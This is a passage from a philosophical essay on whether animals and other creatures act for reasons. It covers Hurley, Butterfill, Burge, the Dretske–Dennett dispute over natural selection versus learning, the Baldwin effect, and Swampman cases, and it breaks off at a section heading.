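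Hurley thinks a later version of the experiment counts against the view that Sheba knew what to do all along but could not stop herself from reaching for the bigger pile. Boysen's group offered five chimpanzees a choice between a dish of sweets and a numeral. Resisting sweets in favour of a numeral should be especially hard, yet three of the five did as well as they did with two numerals. The other two chose at chance level. Hurley suggests that the numerals made a reason available to the animals, rather than just helping them to resist temptation. The result is weak evidence because there were so few chimpanzees, but she says that her argument requires only that this be possible.

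People, too, can reason well about some problems and badly about others with the same logical form. Suppose four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and someone has to test the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. They should turn over the D and the 7, but 90 to 95 percent of people choose wrongly, including people with training in logic. Most people choose correctly when the rule is that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement, so testing it means looking for cheats. It would be odd to say that someone who catches a cheat has no reason for checking a particular card just because they would fail the abstract version.

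A thermostat does not meet the second condition. It has a little flexibility, because it switches the heating on or off according to the conditions and can work towards different target temperatures. But nothing in the device makes it true that it is failing to reach one target rather than succeeding in reaching another. Hurley considers adding more complex machinery, such as a system that predicts the results of its own outputs and compares alternatives before acting, but she doubts that complexity alone would be enough. Drawing on Millikan, she thinks the creature's surroundings and history also have to give it functions.

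So Hurley's view depends on an animal's evolutionary past as well as its present capacities. Its flexibility now makes it a candidate for having reasons, but its past helps determine what would count as a mistake. She concedes that she has no decisive argument that this is enough. She replies to the demanding view that concepts don't solve the problem either. Suppose a person makes an inference about social rank but not about fruit. Having concepts doesn't by itself determine whether that person is misapplying a general rule or correctly following a narrower one that covers only social rank.

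The cuckoo chick probably satisfies the second condition, since evolution gives us grounds for saying that it makes a mistake when it pushes out something harmless. Its flexibility is more doubtful. A chick that repeats the same movement after failing to get an egg over the rim is persistent, but Hurley asks for more than that. We would want to know whether it could get rid of an egg in a quite different way when its usual method could not work, or use the same movement for another purpose. If it has only the one routine, it has no reason of its own for pushing. Infants do much better on this test, because even a one-year-old can pull a cloth to get a toy on one occasion and crawl to it on another.

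### Acting well without knowing why

People often do sensible things without any view of why they are sensible. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Stephen Butterfill describes someone who sees the last bus about to leave and starts to run. They might reach the bus before it goes, or the driver might see them running and wait. Either possibility would be a good reason to run, but the runner may feel only dismay at the thought of missing the bus.

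Butterfill concludes that some purposive actions occur because they are in fact reasonable, and others because the agent takes them to be reasonable. He thinks that infants, dogs and rats perform actions of the first kind, and that adults perform both kinds.

Butterfill draws this distinction by comparing two theories of what makes something an agent's reason. Ashwin buys lilies for Sarah to cheer her up. Sarah likes lilies, and she also likes being given flowers of any kind. On one theory, Ashwin's state of mind determines which of these facts is his reason. On the other, which Butterfill associates with Millikan, it depends on how the act is supposed to work. If buying lilies has cheered people up in the past because they liked lilies, and Ashwin buys them now because of those successes, then Sarah's liking for lilies is his reason. Butterfill thinks each theory is right about one kind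 of action, although philosophers usually treat them as rival theories of all action.

Butterfill also argues that a belief can move someone to act without giving them a reason. In his example, Richard wants a junior colleague to think well of him and believes she is very rich. This belief drives him to do her favours, even though he is convinced that favours don't impress rich people. Her wealth explains his behaviour, but it isn't his reason. Butterfill infers that a state of mind can make something our reason only if we see how it could justify the act.

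This may be too strong. Richard thinks that his colleague's wealth makes favours pointless, so his act conflicts with his own judgement. A rat that presses a lever for sugar makes no such judgement. The example shows that a belief doesn't supply a reason for an act when the agent thinks it counts against that act, but it doesn't settle the case of a creature that cannot think about reasons. Butterfill allows that there are reasons for which the rat acts, but he reserves the phrase "done for reasons" for agents who are aware of their reasons. His disagreement with Hurley is therefore partly about terminology.

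Hans-Johann Glock argues more directly that animals can act for reasons. He holds that people's reasons are usually facts, not states of mind, and that an animal can likewise act in light of a fact it perceives if that fact bears on something it wants. The animal doesn't need language or thoughts about reasons to do this, but its lack of language does limit which thoughts we can ascribe to it. A dog's behaviour can show that it thinks the cat is up the tree, but hardly anything it does could show that it expects its owner back the day after tomorrow.

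McDowell could reply that being guided by a fact is different from treating it as a reason. Glock and Hurley would agree, but they would deny that acting for a reason requires treating a fact as a reason. Ordinary usage seems to support them, since we readily say that the dog is barking because it thinks the cat is up there. McDowell's more demanding view is more plausible as an account of acting for reasons that one could defend to others.

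Neither Butterfill nor Glock attributes a reason to the cuckoo chick just because pushing an egg out of the nest is useful. For Butterfill, even an unreflective purposive act must come from a goal that could have led to different acts and normally leads to one that suits the situation. For Glock, the chick must perceive that there is an egg in the nest and want something to which that fact is relevant. Psychologists can test for this kind of wanting, for example by seeing whether an animal stops working for an outcome that has lost its value.

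### Agents that need no reasons

Tyler Burge thinks philosophers have made agency too intellectual. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he describes a *primitive agency* that extends to single-celled creatures such as amoebae. As Pollon reports, Burge begins with examples such as swimming, eating, mating and navigating, and says they are all "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism", which comes from its central capacities and not just from one of its parts. A paramecium, a single-celled pond creature, acts as a whole when it turns its body so that its gullet faces some food, but not when proteins pass through its outer membrane.

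The cuckoo chick is clearly a primitive agent in Burge's sense. It uses its whole body to push the egg, the pushing has a function, and its nervous system coordinates the movement. This doesn't show that it acts for a reason, because Burge doesn't require primitive agents to have beliefs, desires or intentions.

Burge doesn't count some things a whole animal does as action, such as shivering, sneezing or a deer freezing in headlights. Pollon points out that these involve the whole organism and have functions, so Burge can exclude them only if they don't come from the animal's central capacities. In larger animals, Burge roughly treats as central whatever the central nervous system controls. But the brain also controls shivering and sneezing, and a paramecium has no nervous system. Pollon concludes that, on any straightforward biological reading, all behaviour would count as action. Burge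 could exclude sneezing by requiring an intention, but that would return him to the kind of theory he set out to replace.

Burge says his description is a guide, not a definition. Pollon replies that an account is trivial if no biological finding could contradict it. This objection is rather harsh, since we can tell swimming from the movement of proteins without a definition. But Burge's account is least clear about automatic responses that involve the whole animal, and some people would count the chick's pushing as one.

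Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, identifies agency by a pattern of behaviour instead of a central controller. A purposive system is *persistent*, meaning that it keeps heading for its goal when something disturbs it, and *plastic*, meaning that it can change its route. A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns whichever way the gazelle turns. An amoeba hunting a paramecium shows a similar pattern, although it tracks its prey by chemicals and engulfs it. In both cases we can explain a movement by saying that the goal required it in the circumstances.

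In an earlier article, Fulda applied this approach to bacteria. The bacterium *E. coli* swims in fairly straight runs, broken by tumbles that leave it pointing in a random direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of food is rising, so on the whole it moves towards food. Some researchers conclude that bacteria think, while others treat them as mere mechanisms. Fulda rejects both views and holds that a bacterium is an agent with no mind. On his account, acting for reasons involves representing goals mentally, and it is only the most familiar kind of agency.

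Fulda denies that thermostats and guided missiles are agents because their goals come from their designers, whereas an organism's goals are its own. A missile may be at least as persistent and plastic as a bacterium, so its behaviour alone cannot disqualify it. Fulda separates an organism's purposes from what its parts evolved to do, but for machines, at least, he makes agency depend on where the goals came from.

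In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea treat an organism as an agent to the extent that its behaviour is guided from within. They think that something larger always guides goal-directed behaviour. A dung beetle, for example, uses polarised light from the sky to roll its ball away from the dung pile in a straight line, and it gets lost if researchers block its upward view with a tiny shield. A swimmer carried out to sea by a current is directed from outside, but when a swimmer heads out to escape noisy children, large patterns of activity in the swimmer's own brain direct the muscles. Agency in this sense has many degrees. A falling rock has practically none, *E. coli* has some, and sunflowers "may well be agents".

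In *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, Desmond and Huneman define an agent as a system that has a purpose, does as much as it can to achieve that purpose as its surroundings change, and is a cause of the result. The last condition excludes a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl, but not an Arctic poppy that turns to follow the sun. Drawing on Kant, they argue that rational beings like us cannot avoid seeing organisms as agents, and that biology needs the idea of agency. But they don't think the poppy has agency in the way it has mass.

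Many biologists object that an organism's pursuit of goals itself needs explaining, and that natural selection explains it. Desmond and Huneman partly agree. They say a stag's purpose of gaining mates can explain why it fights, but to explain why stags have that purpose, we have to mention that stags without it left fewer offspring. They deny that this makes the purpose redundant in explaining what the stag does.

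### Plants that keep time

If sunflowers and poppies are agents, the scarlet gilia may be one too, since it changes colour with the season, which helps it reproduce. Burge denies that plants are agents because he holds that they don't behave at all. Pollon notes that biologists commonly speak of plant behaviour, so Burge's view looks more like a decision about how to use the word "behaviour" than a discovery about plants. Pollon proposes that basic agents move through their surroundings towards the best overall place to be, balancing needs that may compete. This excludes rooted plants but includes *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled green alga that swims.

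Burge might instead say that plants differ from animals because plants don't represent anything. He believes that the simplest minds belong to animals that perceive, such as bees and spiders. When a person walks towards us, the image in our eyes grows, but we see someone of constant size. Psychologists explain this by treating our perceptions as accurate or inaccurate about the person's real size. Burge argues that explanations of this kind are distinctive of psychology, and that no science treats a plant's inner states as accurate or inaccurate.

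But biologists do treat the circadian clocks of plants in this way. These clocks are networks of chemical reactions inside cells that repeat about every 24 hours, and light and temperature keep them in step with the day. *Lavatera*, a flowering plant, uses its clock to turn its leaves during the night towards where the sun will rise. *Arabidopsis*, a small relative of mustard, uses its clock to build up chemical defences for the time of day when insects usually attack. When researchers disrupt these clocks by altering genes or changing the lighting, they explain what goes wrong by saying that the clock no longer matches the time of day.

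A plant's clock can be accurate without being useful to the plant, which counts against a possible reply from Burge that "accurate" here just means "useful to the plant". Suppose a new insect evolved to attack *Arabidopsis* slightly later, when the plant's defences had run down. The clock would be as accurate as before, but its accuracy would now help the insect. The idea of accuracy doesn't apply to some other clocks. One species of Somali cavefish has lived in darkness for about two million years, and its clock runs on a cycle of roughly 47 hours. The clock still regulates processes inside the fish, but matching day and night is no longer its function, so the long cycle doesn't make it inaccurate.

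The objection succeeds against the claim that only minds have states whose accuracy explains what they do. It is more sensible to conclude that having such states isn't enough for a mind than to say that plants have minds. A wristwatch also has an inner part that keeps track of the time, and nobody thinks it has a point of view. What the whole organism can do with its information seems a better guide to whether it has a mind. An animal can combine what it sees and feels with the position of its body to direct its movements towards a particular object.

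This makes Burge's task harder than the others', because he wants primitive agency to include amoebae and exclude plants, and neither the word "behaviour" nor the idea of accuracy separates the two. Babcock and McShea can accept plants as agents of a low degree, but we then learn very little about reasons from knowing that something is an agent in their sense. A sunflower and a cuckoo chick can both be agents even if nothing has ever counted, for either of them, in favour of what it does.

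## Whether selection over generations can do what learning does

Dretske and Dennett agree that whether an animal acts for reasons depends partly on the past. Dretske requires the animal itself to have learned from what happened to it, while Dennett thinks that what happened to its ancestors can take the place of such learning. They argued about this in print in the early 1990s. Much of the dispute depends on how much natural selection explains about any one animal, which is a question in the philosophy of biology.

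### Dennett's objection and Dretske's answer

Dennett (1991) objects that natural selection and engineering can connect an inner state to the right movement just as well as learning from reward can. His chapter in *Dretske and His Critics*, *Ways of Establishing Harmony*, concerns the fit between what a state is about and what it makes the body do. A state that registers an egg is useful to a cuckoo chick only if it makes the chick push the egg out of the nest. Muscles don't respond to what a state means, so some process has to connect the state to the right movement.

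A year later, Dennett (1992) made the same point in *Do-It-Yourself Understanding*. His title mocks the demand that a creature must produce its understanding by its own efforts before it counts as the creature's own. We don't usually think less of an ability because it is inborn. A foal that stands within an hour of birth is standing just as much as a child who took a year to learn. Dretske could reply that the comparison doesn't apply, because he wants an animal's reasons to explain why it behaves as it does, and a foal's ability to stand doesn't have to be explained by anyone's reasons.

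His answer to Dennett relies on a claim that the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober made in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). Suppose a school admits children to a certain class only if they read at third-grade level. The policy explains why everyone in the room reads at that level, but not why Sam, one of the children, does. That depends on how Sam learned to read. A different policy would have put different children in the room, but it would not have changed how well Sam reads. Sober thought that natural selection likewise explains why a population consists of individuals with a certain trait, but not why any one of them has it.

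If so, we can explain why cuckoo chicks in general push eggs by saying that pushers left more offspring, partly because the state that triggered their pushing indicated an egg. But any particular chick pushes when it feels an egg because it inherited genes that built its nervous system in a certain way, and what the state indicated to earlier chicks doesn't help explain why this chick pushes. The bird that learned to eat red pellets is different, because what its visual state indicated while it was learning helps explain why that same bird now pecks at red things.

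This deals with only half of Dennett's objection, because Sober's claim doesn't apply to design. A particular thermostat controls its furnace because an engineer wired it to do so. To answer the design half, Dretske has to rely on his other point, that the knowledge and the purpose were the engineer's.

### What cumulative selection adds

Karen Neander replied to Sober in 1988 and again in 1995 that his classroom example omits an effect of natural selection. Selection changes the population in which the next mutations will occur, so it affects which traits turn up later, whereas the school's policy has no effect on who applies.

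This effect can be large. Suppose a useful trait requires two mutations, the first of which is useful by itself. The population has 10,000 births per generation, and the second mutation occurs in one birth in 100,000. If only one animal in each generation carries the first mutation, it would take about 100,000 generations on average for both to occur in the same animal. Once selection has spread the first mutation to the whole population, the second can complete the pair in any of the 10,000 births, so the pair should appear about once in ten generations.

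In this example, selection for the first mutation makes the pair 10,000 times more likely to arise in any generation. Selection therefore helps to produce complex traits, rather than merely sorting those that chance supplies. Neander concluded that selection also helps to explain why individual animals have the traits they do, since without it hardly any animal would have been able to inherit them.

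Sober could accept the arithmetic. On his view, as Birch (2012) describes it in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, selection can explain how a trait arose in a population and how common it became, but not why a particular individual has it. In his 1995 reply to Neander, Sober defended this with a small family tree of organisms that have one parent each. Selection favours a trait G over its alternative B. Organism 2 has B and leaves no offspring, while organism 3 has G and leaves two, organisms 4 and 5. Selection explains why organism 3 had more offspring than organism 2. But if selection had favoured B instead, organism 4 still would not have existed with B. Either organism 3 would have failed to reproduce, and organism 4 would never have existed, or organism 3 would have reproduced anyway and passed on G.

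The same reasoning applies to Neander's case. If the first mutation had stayed rare, the first animal to carry both mutations would almost certainly never have been born, rather than being born with only one of them.

Birch shows that something can explain why an animal exists without explaining why it has its traits. Suppose that people's ancestors did better because they had an appendix. Their success helps to explain why any person alive today exists, but not why that person has an opposable thumb. Sober uses the example of a visit to a restaurant, where his sweet tooth explains why there is a dessert in front of him, but not why it is cake rather than ice cream.

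### Whether this chick could have been born without the trait

Sober's argument depends on the further assumption that organism 4 could not have had different parents. Otherwise, if selection had favoured B, organism 4 might have been born to a parent with B and inherited B from it. Pust, in *Natural Selection Explanation and Origin Essentialism* (2001), drew attention to *origin essentialism*, a view that rules this out and that many philosophers take from Saul Kripke. It holds that an organism could not have had parents other than its actual ones, so a child of other parents would have been a different organism, however similar.

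Mohan Matthen and others objected that a scientific account of selection shouldn't depend on intuitions about identity. Witteveen (2019), in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*, defends Sober's side and answers that critics who reject these intuitions must still say which other animals could have been this animal's parents. They must then show that a change in what selection favoured would have caused this very animal to be born to one of them. Nobody seems to have done this, and it is hard to imagine how anyone could. If a different cuckoo had laid a different egg in the nest, for example, it is unclear what would make the chick that hatched from it *this* chick.

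Bence Nanay tried to avoid the problem by arguing from competition. Where food is limited, an animal's mother may have survived only because rivals without her trait died, so the animal's trait seems to depend on selection against those rivals. Helgeson (2013), in *What selection can and cannot explain*, replies that this does not answer Sober's question, which was why an organism has its traits rather than "the very same individual having different traits". Witteveen points out that if the mother had starved, her offspring would not have existed, so it could not have had a different trait.

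Birch accepts origin essentialism for the sake of argument but rejects the test that Sober's side uses to decide what explains what. On this test, selection for G helps to explain why an organism has G rather than B only if the organism would have had B under the opposite selection. Birch's counterexample is a failed trip from London to Paris, when there are leaves on the line in London and the train drivers in Paris are on strike. Clearing the leaves alone would not have got the traveller to Paris, and neither would ending the strike alone. The test therefore implies, absurdly, that neither the leaves nor the strike helps to explain why the traveller is still in London.

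Biology provides similar cases. Suppose a moth is dark because its parents carried a gene for dark colouring, and selection was so strong that pale parents would have died before breeding. If its parents had carried the gene for pale colouring, the moth would never have existed, so it would not have been pale. By the test, its parents' genes don't help to explain why it is dark rather than pale. They obviously do, so Birch concludes that the test is too strict and that selection's failure to pass it proves little.

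He prefers Michael Strevens's method for explaining why one thing happened rather than another. We construct the most plausible story in which the other thing happened, then see which actual events would have had to be different. Suppose we ask why a bat has fur rather than feathers. In any plausible story in which that bat has feathers, its ancestors went through a long series of changes that actual selection would have eliminated. The story therefore requires different selection as well as different mutations, so selection helps explain the bat's fur.

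This argument seems right about bats, but it supports Dennett less than he might hope. On Strevens's method, the answer depends on the alternative we have in mind. If we ask why a cuckoo chick pushes eggs out rather than, say, sharing the nest, the alternative would require elaborate adaptations and so a different history of selection. If we ask why it pushes rather than doing nothing, a single damaging mutation in the egg might be enough to produce the alternative, with selection exactly as it was. Dretske's question is of this second kind, since he wants to know why a certain inner state leads to pushing in this chick when it might have led to nothing. Birch's argument doesn't obviously show that selection helps to answer that question.

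Witteveen thinks that Birch's argument fails in any case because it misunderstands questions of the form "why this rather than that?" We take something for granted when we ask such questions. When we ask why this chick is a pusher rather than a non-pusher, we seem to assume that the chick exists, so events that merely brought it into existence can't be the answer. But Birch's moth is still an awkward case, because the test that made the parents' genes irrelevant came from a defender.

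### Where learning differs

Dretske's answer would fail if Sober's claim also applied to learning. The bird tries pecking at many things, and the kinds of peck that bring good food become more common, which looks much like selection. One might then say that the process explains why the bird's pecks are mostly at red pellets but doesn't explain anything about any individual peck.

But the members of the population in this case are pecks, or the connections in the brain that produce them, so the bird corresponds to the classroom, not to Sam. An admissions policy explains facts about the classroom, such as how well its children read on average, and the same classroom would have had a different average under another policy. Likewise, the same bird would have lacked its habit if red pellets had tasted foul. The process changed a bird that already existed, but no such process changed the chick.

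So selection and learning do differ, and the difference gives Dretske a reason for ignoring the success of earlier plants, which his remark about the gilia did not provide. If Sober is right, the earlier plants' success doesn't explain why this plant turns pale.

Tim Lewens described a borderline case in which a trait develops in an animal only if enough of the animals around it have the same trait, and selection keeps their number high. Selection then affects how that animal develops. Witteveen classifies this as a developmental explanation that happens to involve selection, which seems fair. The case suggests that Sober's claim depends on whether a process acts on an individual that already exists, and selection sometimes does.

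It is much less clear that the difference matters for acting on reasons. Dretske needs it to matter because he thinks reasons are always structuring causes, but someone who thinks a reason can simply set off an action does not. On that view, if Fred's belief that there is beer in the fridge sends him to the kitchen, we can say he went because of what he believed, and leave psychologists and biologists to explain how people came to be moved by their beliefs. We could then accept everything Sober says and still allow that an inborn state is the chick's reason for pushing. The chick might lack a reason on other grounds, for example if it doesn't want anything that pushing would bring about.

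It is also odd to make a question about reasons depend on whether a cuckoo could have had different parents. Dretske could accept this, since philosophical questions are often connected in unexpected ways. But few people who wonder whether a chick has a reason for what it does would expect the answer to turn on which parents it could have had.

### When descendants inherit what their ancestors learned

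Over many generations, a learned behaviour can become an inherited one. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated this in their 1987 paper *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*. They wanted to show how learning could speed up evolution even though parents never pass on what they have learned.

Each simulated organism has a brain with 20 possible connections, each either present or absent, which allows 2²⁰ (1,048,576) arrangements. Only one is useful. The others are all equally useless, even those with 19 of the 20 settings right, so no series of small improvements leads to the useful one.

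Each connection had a gene with three possible forms. One made the connection present, another made it absent, and the third left it open for the organism to set during its life. Hinton and Nowlan began with 1,000 organisms with random genes. On average, half of an organism's settings were open, a quarter were fixed correctly and a quarter were fixed wrongly. Every organism had 1,000 attempts to guess its open settings. If it found the good arrangement, it stopped guessing, and the earlier it did so, the more likely it was to become a parent. An organism born with every connection set correctly was 20 times as likely to be chosen as a parent as one that never succeeded. Offspring received a mixture of their two parents' genes, and a parent passed on its open settings as open, whatever it had guessed.

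Without learning, the good arrangement would be almost impossible to find and keep. A population of 1,000 would produce it by chance about once in 1,000 generations, and that organism's genes would then mix with those of a mate that had many settings wrong. With learning, an organism can find the arrangement if it is born with no setting fixed wrongly and few enough open ones to guess in time. An organism with ten settings open and the other ten right has 1,024 combinations to try, so it has about a 62 percent chance of success in 1,000 attempts. The chance that all 20 of an organism's settings are either right or open is (3/4)²⁰, or about 1 in 315, so roughly three of the first 1,000 organisms have any chance of learning the arrangement.

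Once some organisms succeeded, their genes spread. The wrong settings disappeared within a few dozen generations, and correct inherited settings replaced many of the open ones, because an organism with less to guess succeeded sooner. But many others stayed open, because an organism with only three open settings has eight combinations to try, and being born with one more of them right saves it very little time.

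Biologists call the general process the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, one of those who proposed it in the 1890s. The simulation is extremely simple. For instance, its good arrangement never changes, whereas in a changing world learning would keep more of its value. But it still shows that selection can gradually take over a task from learning.

This raises a problem for Dretske's view. A line of birds could begin with ancestors that all had to learn to eat red pellets. Later birds might hatch with a tendency to peck at small bright things, and so learn faster. Still later ones might already prefer reddish things and need only a few pecks to learn, until eventually a bird hatches that pecks at red pellets straight away. On Dretske's view, this bird has no reason for pecking, although its ancestors did. Yet it has the same kind of visual state, which leads to the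 same movement and gets it the same food. It seems strange that the bird should lack a reason just because it didn't have to learn by trial and error.

The birds in between are also a problem for Dretske. A bird that needed only two pecks to form the habit got it mostly from its ancestors and a little from its own experience. Dretske could say that it acts for a reason to a small degree, but he would then have to give up the sharp distinction between the bird and the chick, and his position would start to resemble Dennett's.

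He can reply that if red pellets had tasted foul, the learner would have formed a different habit, whereas the bird that hatched with the habit would have pecked at them anyway. If the later bird can no longer adjust, something has changed. But a bird can hatch with a preference and still be able to lose it. It might stop after one or two foul pellets, and if the pellets taste good, that taste may help to keep the habit going. Its later pecks might then depend a good deal on its experience, even though its first did not. A learned habit can also become so fixed that the animal carries on when the food has turned bad. So whether an animal inherited or learned a behaviour doesn't settle how responsive it is to the results. If that responsiveness is what the descendants would lack, it is better to look for it directly than to infer it from how they acquired the behaviour.

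### Trial and selection as a common pattern

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, learning and evolution both search for the same arrangement by trying things and keeping what works. Dennett has long believed that all adaptation works this way. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, traces the idea to a 1975 paper in which Dennett argued that whenever something becomes better adapted, generating and testing must be responsible. If Dennett is right, the Darwinian, Skinnerian and Popperian creatures on his scale of minds differ mainly in whether the things tested are mutations, actions or imagined actions, and Dretske's distinction between learning and evolution is between two versions of the same process.

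Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini oppose both Darwin's theory of natural selection and B. F. Skinner's theory of learning by reward, but in *What Darwin Got Wrong* they too describe the two as "virtually identical". Both theories start with a varied population, of organisms in one case and habits in the other, and let the surroundings determine which members become more common. Both processes also tend to get stuck, since neither allows for a change that makes things worse now but leads to a larger gain later. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini argue that since psychologists have given up Skinner's theory, biologists should give up Darwin's. This doesn't follow, since Skinner's theory is inadequate for people largely because they can think ahead, and a theory of evolution doesn't have to allow for that.

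But one of their comparisons counts against Dretske. Scrooge can turn down the thermostat because he thinks he would be richer if he didn't heat the office. Frogs don't evolve longer tongues merely because longer ones *would* catch more flies; some frogs must have them first. Learning by reward has the same limitation, because only rewards the animal has actually received can strengthen a habit. If Scrooge acts for a reason because he can consider what would happen, the bird that learns by reward is no closer to acting for a reason than the cuckoo chick is.

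Godfrey-Smith thinks Dennett's generalisation is false, because classical conditioning is an exception. Pavlov's dogs heard a bell before they received food, and came to salivate at the sound. They learned that the bell predicted food, so a response they already had began to come at a more useful time. They didn't try out various responses to the bell and keep the one that brought a reward.

An animal can learn by association through a very simple mechanism. Suppose one neuron fires when there is food, another fires when a bell rings, and both connect to a third that causes salivation. At first only the food neuron is strong enough to make the third one fire. If the bell regularly comes with food, the bell neuron regularly fires at about the same time as the third. Connections between neurons that fire together get stronger, so eventually the bell alone causes salivation. Nothing in this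 process detects whether salivating did any good. Godfrey-Smith points out that an animal could learn this way even if it were completely unable to tell good outcomes from bad ones.

Some psychologists doubt that classical conditioning and learning from results are distinct. When a rat presses a lever more often after getting food, it may have learned that the feeling of pressing predicts food, just as a bell might. Godfrey-Smith replies that this would lead the rat to expect food after the lever went down, but would not lead it to press. Classical conditioning can change when an animal responds to events, but to learn to bring those events about, the animal must be sensitive to the results of its actions.

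Classical conditioning also seems to be more widespread among animals than learning from reward. Researchers have found it in nearly every group of animals with a left and a right side that they have tested, including the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. They have reported learning from reward in some groups, including bees and crabs, but not in spiders or wasps. Godfrey-Smith is cautious about these gaps, because experimenters may have used the wrong tests or not published their failures.

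*Learning and Selection* (2008), a paper in *Biology and Philosophy*, concludes that some learning is a selection process but much of it isn't. That is a problem for teleosemanticists who say that an inner state gets its content only from selection. They would have to find another source of content for many learned states, or deny that those states have content.

Dretske must also decide whether an animal's behaviour has to have succeeded for the animal to have beliefs. If classically conditioned animals, such as the sea slugs that Lockery and Stich discussed, still have simple beliefs, then he requires only that the animal's own experience shaped its behaviour. If he requires success too, then many animals that learn lack such beliefs, just as the cuckoo chick does. His account of desire depends on reinforcement, which pushes him towards requiring success.

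Godfrey-Smith still agrees with Dennett that natural selection has a kind of primacy, because it produced all the other ways of adapting. But the first of these to work within a single lifetime was probably classical conditioning, which doesn't work by selection. Trial-and-error learning seems to have evolved later, probably several times, in animals already capable of classical conditioning.

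## Whether a creature without a history could act for reasons

Any account that bases content or reasons on evolution, learning from reward or classical conditioning implies that a creature with no past would lack them. Donald Davidson described such a creature in a 1987 thought experiment. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. His body breaks up into its elements, and by coincidence the tree turns into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

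Davidson thought that Swampman would have no thoughts and would mean nothing by the sounds it made. It could not recognise Davidson's friends, for instance, because it had never known them. He allowed that it might come to think after some time dealing with the world. Millikan had imagined a similar double in 1984 and denied that it would have any beliefs or intentions. In *On Swampkinds* (1996), she explains that Davidson was worried about the double's lack of a personal past, and she mainly about its lack of ancestors.

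These conclusions are hard to accept. If Swampman finds itself standing in water and climbs onto the bank, the obvious explanation is that the water is wet and the bank is dry. Papineau (2022) defends a historical theory in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, but even he says it would seem odd to deny that Swampman can represent such things. Swampman has all the abilities of an adult philosopher but no past, whereas the cuckoo chick has a long evolutionary past and perhaps only one routine.

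On Dretske's account, Swampman has no beliefs, because no reward ever recruited its inner states to control its movements. Teleosemanticists who rely on selected functions must say that its states represent nothing. The case is also awkward for Hurley, who relies partly on a creature's history to determine what counts as a mistake.

### A person who is five minutes old

Ludwig uses a similar case against Dretske. Suppose we became convinced that someone had existed for only five minutes. Ludwig thinks we would still be comfortable explaining this person's actions by citing reasons, and that this is clearest in one's own case. Someone who discovered that they were five minutes old would presumably still think that they had opened the window because they wanted some air. On Dretske's account they would be wrong, because asking for their reasons means asking what they learned, and they have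 learned nothing relevant. Ludwig concludes that we aren't asking about the distant past when we ask why people do things.

Some philosophers would object that five minutes is too short for anyone to have thoughts about the world. Ludwig replies that we can extend this to 30 years, provided that the person's dispositions did not come from reward. This is harder to imagine than it sounds, because anyone with a normal brain would spend 30 years learning from results. We have to picture someone whose habits were all in place at the start and never needed to change.

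Dretske's defenders could also say that the example assumes what it should prove, that a person without the right history can have beliefs. Ludwig answers that our ability to make sense of the case is itself some evidence against Dretske. It is weak evidence about what beliefs are, since we can also make sense of a story in which water contains no hydrogen, but it is better evidence about what we want to know when we ask for someone's reasons.

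### A car that nobody built

*Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes a case Dretske gave in reply. A whirlwind throws together a car that matches his Toyota Tercel molecule for molecule. Its fuel gauge would respond to the petrol in the tank just as his does. But nobody designed this gauge, so it doesn't have the function of indicating the fuel level, and Dretske thinks it doesn't represent that level either. He expects us to agree, and then to say the same about Swampman.

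The car differs from Swampman in an important way, because its fuel gauge matters only to whoever drives it. If Dretske got in and began to rely on the needle, it would acquire a use, much as Dennett's coin-tester does when somebody puts it to work in Panama. Swampman's inner states don't need an outside user, because Swampman already relies on them to find its way about. The car may show that a mechanism nobody uses represents nothing, but most of Dretske's critics could accept that.

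Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, makes a similar point with a living body. He imagines having a heart attack just as a chance duplicate of him appears, clutching its chest in the same way. He says that something is wrong with him but not with the duplicate, since nothing ever selected its "heart" for pumping. This example is less convincing than the car. The duplicate will die if its blood stops moving, and a doctor could save it by the usual treatment, so we can explain why pumping matters to it without mentioning ancestors.

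### Water, Swampman and what matters to us

Papineau used to say that a good enough theory could overrule our intuitions about Swampman. He changed his mind when a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it would be all right to kill and eat Swamppeople. Papineau (2001), in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, recalls first thinking that they might be conscious, which would be a reason to spare them. The student pointed out that most people think cows are conscious and eat them anyway. Killing seems clearly wrong when the victim can make plans and form relationships, and Swamppeople could do neither if their states had no content. Papineau agreed that eating them would be wrong.

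Papineau's new reply compares teleosemantics with chemistry. People pick out water as the clear, tasteless, drinkable liquid, and chemists discovered that this liquid is H₂O. We can imagine a world where some other liquid fits the description, but that doesn't refute the chemists. In the same way, he says, we pick out beliefs and desires by the role they play in a person's life, and teleosemantics is a theory about which states play that role in the actual world. Swampman is no counterexample because he doesn't exist. If there were plenty of real Swamppeople, the theory would be false.

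This also explains why we would spare Swampman. A traveller dying of thirst would not refuse the other liquid for having the wrong molecules, because the traveller cares about the role it plays. Papineau thinks we also care about the role of beliefs and desires, whatever fills it. He adds that we could even say Swampman *has* beliefs, if "belief" applies to whatever would play that role in the imagined situation.

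The reply protects teleosemantics but somewhat weakens the idea that history matters for reasons. If the role makes it wrong to eat Swampman, the same role may also make it true that Swampman climbed out of the water for a reason.

Peter Schulte objected that the comparison with water fails because H₂O explains why water behaves as it does, whereas a state's history doesn't explain what the state does now. Swampman's states would do the same things without the history. In his 2022 paper, Papineau answers that the essence of a kind has to explain why certain features keep occurring together, rather than how each instance behaves. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have sharp senses and can swoop, because similar selection pressures shaped them separately. Animals that represent things also share many features, such as the ability to recognise the same thing from different angles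 and to improve their responses by learning. Papineau thinks natural selection explains why these features occur together, and is therefore the essence of representation.

Papineau accepts the consequence that nothing could be an aerial insectivore unless selection had shaped it to catch flying insects. But if a bird with a swallow's speed and beak appeared by chance and lived on flies it caught in the air, it would be strange to deny that it was an aerial insectivore. Selection can explain why there are so many of these animals even if an animal can be one without it. Papineau himself allows that we can study representation productively using functions that don't depend on history.

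### Why Millikan thinks Swampman belongs to no relevant kind

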